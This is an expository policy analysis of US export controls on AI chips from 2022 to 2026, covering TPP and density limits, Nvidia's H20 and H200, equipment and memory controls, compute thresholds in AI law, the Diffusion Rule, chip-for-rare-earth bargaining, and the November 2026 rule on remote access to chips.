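In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was as concerned about supercomputers that simulate weapons as about AI. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described "large dual-use AI foundation models" as particularly problematic. These are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, some of them military. BIS still gave military reasons for the controls, including weapons design, target recognition and cyberattacks, but it now asked whether a chip could help train such a model. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for this as the restricted ones.

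Many military uses of AI need far less compute than leading general-purpose models do. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) estimates that training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands to tens of thousands of restricted chips, while training a model that classifies images or steers a robot takes tens to hundreds. CNAS therefore asked BIS for a more explicit strategy.

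### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), issued on October 17, announced that export limits would no longer depend on the speed of a chip's links to other chips, which Nvidia had reduced in the A800. A data center chip above the old processing speed limit of 4,800 now needed a license however slow its links were.

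BIS renamed its measure of speed total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly, because companies had complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, as manufacturers do in their data sheets. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

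A speed limit for single chips still allows a buyer to purchase a larger number of slower ones. CSET thought officials probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 to prevent this, but that figure alone would have covered many video game cards and discontinued data center chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only processor dies with raised transistors count, generally those made at 16 nm or below. The memory stacked beside them is excluded. Newer designs and manufacturing processes do more arithmetic per square millimeter, usually with less electricity, so density indicates how advanced a chip is. BIS set the main limit at 5.92. The A100 scores 6.04, according to *All In*, an analysis of the new rules by the research firm Rhodium Group.

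| Kind of chip | Limits | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data center chip, upper tier (3A090.a) | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | License, usually refused |
| Data center chip, lower tier (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
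| Chip not designed or marketed for data centers | TPP of at least 4,800 | Notice to BIS |

After receiving a notice, officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale could proceed or needed a license. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* called the lower tier a "gray zone" aimed at chips like the A800. The notice requirement also covered the RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. A company could not avoid the limits by splitting a processor into several small chips, because BIS added up the performance of everything on a circuit board.

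### The H100, the A800 and the H20

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but BIS does not count the half that depends on skipping zeros. The remaining 1,979 trillion or so gives a TPP of 15,832. The A800 now needed a license too, because its slower links no longer exempted it.

On November 9, 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the new limits, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips. The most powerful was the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*.

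| Chip | TPP | Die area | Density | Links to other chips | Requirement for China after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | License |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | 400 GB/s | License |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.91 | 900 GB/s | None |

The H20 was far below both limits of the upper tier. The lower tier required notice for chips with the H20's density starting at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 fell short by 32 points, or 1.3 percent. It was also 9 percent below the density of 3.2 at which chips with its TPP required notice.

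Nvidia kept the density low by using the H100's large die with much of it switched off. Wccftech reported that 78 of the die's 144 processing units were active, but BIS counts the whole die, including the inactive parts. *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a page in EvoKernel's database of chip specifications, lists an area of 814 square millimeters for the H200, which uses the same die. On a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, the same speed would have raised the density above 3.2 and required notice.

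The new limits made training in China more expensive. A buyer needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and each H20 contained as much silicon as an H100. But Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed, because BIS had dropped link speed from its limits. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limits to let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day." BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

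### Memory and the running of models

Neither TPP nor density measures memory, and the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100. It held 96 gigabytes and could deliver 4.0 terabytes per second to the processor, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second. This made the H20 good for inference, which means running a trained model.

A language model generates one token, or short piece of text, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, reading these 70 gigabytes takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic takes under half a millisecond on either chip, so nearly all the time goes to reading memory. At best, the H20 generates 57 tokens per second, 19 percent more than the H100's 48. Patel and colleagues likewise put the H20's advantage in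 running language models at more than 20 percent.

This advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can then read the weights once for all users, but the arithmetic grows with each one. In the same example, the H20 falls behind the H100 at about 45 simultaneous users. Long conversations raise that number, because the chip also has to reread each user's earlier text. Tom's Hardware rated the H20 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work, so the comparison depends heavily on the task.

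Inference became more important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by first writing out long chains of reasoning. Developers also use this output to train other models. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged BIS to extend its limits to inference chips. Memory has also become scarcer relative to arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's best data center chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

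In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory itself in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A new entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the type used in the H20, delivers about 7. Most such memory comes from South Korea, but the control also covers foreign-made memory under the foreign direct product rule, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

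The aim was to keep Chinese companies from combining their own processors with Korean memory, since no Chinese supplier could yet provide a substitute in quantity. But the entry did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could not legally buy the same memory for its own AI chips.

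### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan's rules took effect in July and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rules followed in September. Neither government named China. Japan required licenses for exports to most of the world but made them easier to get for exports to 42 friendly countries and territories.

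The Dutch already withheld EUV machines. Their new rules required a license for the best immersion machines, which print the finest details in several passes. Each pass has to line up with the one before, and any remaining misalignment is called overlay. The rules covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i. ASML could keep shipping under existing licenses until the end of the year, and China accounted for 46 percent of its machine sales in the third quarter.

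American officials wanted a stricter limit. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV machines, and in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC had apparently made the same way. In October BIS set its own limit at an overlay of 2.4 nm. Rhodium Group found that this limit covered a machine two generations older than the NXT:2000i. To cover Dutch machines, BIS lowered the content rule's threshold to zero for this equipment, though it exempted countries with equivalent controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring licenses for the older machines itself, which restored its control over licensing them.

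Lithography controls hinder the production of AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. Rhodium Group compared two chips that TSMC made at 7 nm without EUV machines. A wafer holds about 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors but only 66 A100s. If 20 defects each ruin one chip, 97 percent of the phone processors still work but only 70 percent of the A100s. Factories without EUV machines print in several passes, which causes more defects, so they can make phone chips profitably long before they can make large AI chips at a reasonable cost.

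The December 2024 rules tightened these controls further by covering 24 more types of equipment and three types of software tools and making 140 additions to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made equipment for certain Chinese factories, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to apply their own controls.

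### Making factories check their customers

A Chinese company could also try to have a restricted chip made at TSMC by lying about its design. CSET noted that contract manufacturers had no technology for checking a design file against the TPP and density limits, so they mostly relied on what customers told them. In October 2023 BIS required them to investigate further if a design had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory. BIS also put the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List, so factories using American technology needed a license to make chips for them.

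Export controls had not fully cut Huawei off from chips made by TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a TSMC die. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo after discovering the match. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

On January 15, 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof. A factory now had to presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nm or below was a restricted AI chip. It could set the presumption aside in three main ways:

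1. The designer was on a list of approved companies, such as Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, or met the conditions for temporary authorization.
2. The factory packaged the chip itself outside China and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company confirmed that the chip was below the transistor limit.

The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. A factory can estimate a chip's transistor count from its die area and manufacturing process, and a packaging company can see whether someone is combining several small dies into a large processor. Neither has to rely on the customer's description of what the chip is for. The burden falls on honest designers of ordinary chips, especially small companies, which have to go through an approved packaging company or apply for approval.

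### Training-compute limits in safety law

Governments also began to use computing power to decide which AI models needed safety rules. On October 30, 2023, thirteen days after BIS announced its new chip limits, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to report the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

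No known model had used 10^26 operations at the time. That is about 300 times as many as GPT-3 used, and 30,000 H100s would need about 14 weeks to perform them at a realistic speed. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. The Commerce Department assigned BIS, which already measured chips to control exports, to write detailed reporting rules for domestic training.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, set a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules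 to models below it.

President Trump revoked the order behind the American reporting requirement on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished its reporting rule. California adopted the 10^26 threshold in a law signed in September 2025. The law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

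Training compute is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before they build a model, whereas they can test the model's abilities only afterward. But it is a rough guide to danger, and it leaves out the computing power that a model like o1 uses when it answers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, though the law he signed a year later used the same threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above the European threshold by June 2025.

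### From China to the whole world

The October 2023 rule had already extended the chip controls well beyond China. Exporters needed a license to send upper-tier chips to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through those countries. They also needed a license to sell such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. CSET expected BIS to refuse a license to send an H100 to Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary but to approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of a French cloud company, whose chips Alibaba could still rent.

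On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) summarized it as a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions. The rule's exceptions and quotas divided the world into three groups.

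| Destination | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No license for companies with headquarters in this group |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | License, usually granted until the country reached its quota |
| China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | License, usually refused |

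BIS expressed the quotas in TPP, which it had designed to measure a single chip. Each country in the middle group could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per company each year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no license and did not count toward the quota.

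Large data center companies could avoid the quotas by obtaining one of two authorizations. The universal authorization let companies based in the first group, the United States and its 18 partners, build in most countries without a license for each shipment. Each company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within the first group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in India. The national authorization let a company from outside the first group, but not from an embargoed country, build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth in a given country by the end of 2027. Both authorizations required strict protection against theft and diversion.

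### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on the weights of AI models, under the number 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as applying to "certain closed" models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights secret. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the executive order. Companies based in the first group could keep such weights outside the embargoed countries if they met security requirements. The bureau would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for most other recipients.

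Although the control covered software, it depended on compute. The number of training operations determined which weights needed a license, so officials did not have to measure a model's abilities. BIS also used the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over weights trained abroad, on the grounds that developers had produced them with advanced chips made with American technology. The chip quotas supported the control by limiting the number of places where anyone could train such a model.

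Published weights were exempt, like other published software. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and no open model was known to have reached the threshold. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1, had been trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The White House added that the rule would not restrict closed models weaker than the best open ones, so the threshold would have had to rise as open models improved.

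The exemption made sense legally, but it meant the control served mainly to make companies guard weights they already wanted to keep secret. The threshold also missed some very capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and performed nearly as well as leading American models on many tests.

### Objections and replies

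Companies had also objected to the October 2022 controls. In comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one said that only a small group of specialists could understand them, and another warned that foreign manufacturers would drop American suppliers. BIS simplified its formula but refused to narrow the foreign direct product rules. It told those who wanted more time that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Another comment warned that Chinese companies could rent foreign computing power. BIS agreed and asked for suggestions, but it did not restrict such rentals in 2023.

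The AI Diffusion Rule met much stronger opposition because it limited what friendly countries could buy. Nvidia called it "misguided" and complained that the government had drafted it in secret. It argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, since the technology was already widely available. Oracle, which rents out data centers in many countries, predicted that Chinese companies would take over most of the market. Microsoft said it could meet the security requirements but later asked the Trump administration to remove the quotas. It thought they would make customers in the middle group doubt they could rely on American suppliers.

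Allies objected to their place in the ranking. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was also awkward in practice because goods move freely within the EU's single market.

Officials replied that most orders were small enough to need no license. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the training of the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries and stop it from moving abroad as chipmaking had. Quotas also addressed smuggling, since a country that could import only 50,000 chips could not easily pass on hundreds of thousands. Defenders of the rule doubted that China could replace American suppliers, because it could not make enough AI chips even for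 itself.

That last reply was convincing for early 2025 but less so for the full quota period, which ran through 2027. The opponents also had a point about Poland and Portugal, which were unlikely to send chips to China but faced the same quota as countries with much closer ties to it. The universal authorization would have reduced the harm to customers there, but it would have made them dependent on a few large, mostly American cloud companies.

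None of these predictions was tested. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), but the Trump administration announced two days before that deadline that it would repeal the rule.

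## Chip sales as bargaining terms and the control of remote access, 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration inherited chip controls that earlier officials had defended on security grounds. It kept most of them but traded several for Chinese rare earths or a share of Nvidia's revenue. In January 2026 the administration opened the way for sales of the H200, a much better chip than any Nvidia could freely sell in China after October 2023. Ten months later it restricted the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy.

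### The Diffusion Rule in limbo

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement. That week President Trump toured the Gulf, where his administration reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic quota for the country was about 50,000 H100s over three years.

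But BIS left the text of the rule in the regulations. Some of its provisions restated older guidance. Companies could not be sure which of those provisions still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the later rule that repealed this one.

Also on May 13, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US law, because Huawei had probably obtained them with the help of American technology. BIS dropped that phrase within days, but China still accused the United States of undermining the tariff truce the two countries had announced on May 12.

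### Blocking the H20, then licensing it for a fee

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The October 2023 limits had not covered memory or links, which were the H20's main strengths. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. AMD received a similar letter about its MI308.

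In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare earths and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China, and said he had asked for 20 percent.

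The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay. Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue, but it wanted the licenses. Critics also objected that taking a 15 percent share did not reduce any military risk from China's use of the H20, and that BIS had no security reason to restrict the chip if it was harmless.

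Little money was at stake, because the Chinese government discouraged purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied the flaws, and officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth from August through October, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million.

### Rare earths and chip-design software

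China had its own choke point in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China mines roughly 70 percent of the world's supply and refines about 90 percent. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries, China began requiring licenses to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers had only small stocks of magnets, and in May a shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week.

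Negotiators reached a tariff truce in Geneva on May 12 that was supposed to ease the problem, but American officials soon complained that China was approving rare-earth licenses too slowly. In late May BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, requiring licenses for sales to China. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and withdrew its financial forecasts. China had accounted for about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue the year before and about 12 percent of Cadence's.

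Chinese engineers could keep using the copies of the chip-design software they had, but without updates or support. The restriction lasted about six weeks. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and on July 2 BIS withdrew the letters that had imposed the restriction. BIS had imposed and lifted one of the strongest chip controls available without any known change in the military danger from Chinese chip design.

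A second round began on September 29, when BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. On October 9 China announced rare-earth controls that closely resembled American export law. Like the American content rule, they would require a foreign company to get a Chinese license for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. They would also require a license if the company had made the goods with Chinese rare-earth technology, as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. China also planned case-by-case reviews of exports for making chips at 14 nm or below.

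Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on "any and all critical software." He and President Xi settled the dispute in South Korea on October 30. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the American side of the deal into effect in November. China also suspended its October controls for a year. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that China would issue general licenses for American buyers of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, effectively removing some controls from 2023.

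| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Raises tariffs and requires licenses for the H20 | Raises tariffs and requires licenses for seven rare earths |
| May | Cuts tariffs, then restricts chip-design software | Cuts tariffs but is slow to license rare earths |
| June and July | Lifts the software restriction and promises H20 licenses | Agrees to approve more rare-earth exports |
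| September and October | Extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Extends rare-earth controls to foreign-made goods |
| November | Suspends the subsidiary rule | Suspends its October controls and offers general licenses |

Trump had already bargained over a penalty on ZTE in 2018, when China had much less to offer or withhold. In 2025 China could stop American factories within weeks. Farrell and Newman's theory of choke points applied to both countries, and from then on American officials had to consider what China might withhold before imposing a new chip control.

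### The H200 and the January 2026 policy

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25 percent of the sales. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and almost seven times as fast as the H20, and it has more and faster memory than either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision on January 15. It left 3A090 unchanged, so exporting the H200 to China still requires a license. Officials had presumed denial, but they would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

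| | TPP | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

BIS evidently set the limits just above AMD's MI325X, much as it had based the 2022 limits on the A100. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still far exceeded the limits.

The seller also has to meet several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

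Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, as the A800 was, would have a quota of zero, while a chip that sells well in the United States can have a large one. Once Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it can apply to send up to 50,000 to China.

The policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an H200 bound for Shanghai has to pass through the United States first. This route also gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, including the H200, with exemptions for chips that stay for American use. A tax on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

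China was again reluctant to buy. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200 chips could not enter the country, but later that month the government reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies.

### Denial or dependence

Two theories conflicted in the H200 decision. One is that the United States should deny China as much compute as it can, and the other is that it should sell China enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

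Jake Sullivan expressed the first theory with the phrase "as large of a lead as possible." Others who have argued for it include Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

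Supporters of denial argue that China is short of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei sells AI chips too, but the equipment controls limit how many Chinese factories can make. If Chinese companies would buy every usable chip Huawei can supply anyway, each H200 adds to China's total supply without replacing a Huawei sale. Supporters of denial also doubt that China would stay dependent on American chips, since its government has wanted to replace foreign chips since at least 2014 and would presumably use imports to cover the gap until its own were ready.

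Huang, Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, have argued for selling chips to China so that its developers depend on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." Huang has called the earlier controls a failure and estimated that China's market for AI chips could be worth $50 billion a year. On this view, if Nvidia could not sell there, Chinese customers' money would fund Huawei's research instead of Nvidia's.

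Software matters more to this argument than revenue does. If Chinese developers have to give up CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, their tools and models will come to work best on Huawei's chips. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so companies in other countries that adopt them might then prefer Huawei's chips too. If China stayed dependent on American chips, the United States could also still threaten to cut off the supply. Jason Matheny made this last point in 2019, when he advised against controlling most chips.

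Companies in both camps have money at stake. Nvidia wants the Chinese market, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. The disagreement is largely about what holds back Huawei. If the limit is factory capacity, selling H200s gives China more computing power now and does little to slow Huawei. If Huawei mainly lacks revenue and customers willing to put up with unfamiliar software, the sales could slow it a good deal. Capacity was probably the tighter limit in 2025 and 2026, which favors blocking sales in the short run. That could change if Chinese factories overcome the equipment controls.

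China's government has told its companies to avoid the H20, which weakens the theory that chip sales will make China dependent. Lutnick's remark about addiction reportedly offended Chinese leaders and hardened their position. But China's resistance also supports part of what Huang fears, since it suggests that China will accept slower progress in AI to give its chipmakers a protected market.

The January policy fell between the two. It offered China limited numbers of a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, an approach close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

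### Bills in Congress

Many members of both parties thought the administration was allowing too many chip sales. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final law in December. The January policy's conditions on American supply resemble the act's requirement but are milder.

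The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress a chance to block sales of advanced AI chips to China, as it can with large arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require chips to be able to report their location, so that officials could tell when one had moved to a country it was not licensed for.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 to 22. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, listed similar Senate proposals for license reviews and chip tracking, along with one to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these bills had become law when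 the story appeared in mid-November.

### Buying chips and renting them

A Chinese company that wants to use American chips outside China can buy them for its own data center or rent them in someone else's. For years, US law treated buying and renting very differently.

Chinese companies' purchases of advanced AI chips have required a license since November 2023, even when the chips never enter China. Some companies apparently doubted that this still applied to Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that it did. Under the January policy, BIS kept a presumption of denial for these subsidiaries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

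Renting remote access to chips did not require an export license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this position in 2014. The customer receives the results of a calculation, but the chip stays where it is, so nothing controlled crosses a border. At the time, this mostly concerned ordinary business software, but by 2025 it meant that a Chinese AI company could train a model on thousands of chips it was not allowed to own.

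The administration had been preparing a rule on remote access for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* mentioned plans to share a draft with the industry as early as September 2026. Around November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule and might use it to answer criticism.

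Much of that criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers and that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to it. Trump suggested, according to ABC News, that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, which would mean that the trade truce had weakened enforcement as well as policy.

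BIS released the rule on November 16. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau unusually attributed its own rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The plan for the rule predated the scandal, but the scandal probably explains the rule's date and unusual attribution.

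### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Following a recent executive order, the text replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout.

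BIS controls an advanced AI chip according to what the data center will do with it, and did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports such a chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a license if they know that it will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data center is located. It also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, because it is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Sellers and data center operators must therefore investigate who owns their customers.

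"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

H200s do the same arithmetic, so the number is the same for them. It would take about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s to reach it.

A Chinese company can do useful work below that threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, so 758 H100s could do the same in about five months. But they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount the Diffusion Rule used to define the most advanced models. The threshold therefore lets small customers operate and train modest models without a license, but requires one for the largest training runs.

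A provider could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a cloud company might rent a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Singapore and another 500 in nearby Johor, Malaysia. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the two work as one system, they provide 15.8 million, and the company needs a license.

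A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data over slow connections, but it would work well for running finished models or training small ones.

| How a Chinese company obtains H200s | Treatment under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Buys them for a data center in China | License, reviewed case by case since January 2026 |
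| Buys them for its own data center in Malaysia | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Rents more than about 760 in another company's data center in Malaysia | No license until November 2026; now a license, reviewed case by case |
| Rents fewer than that | No license for remote access |

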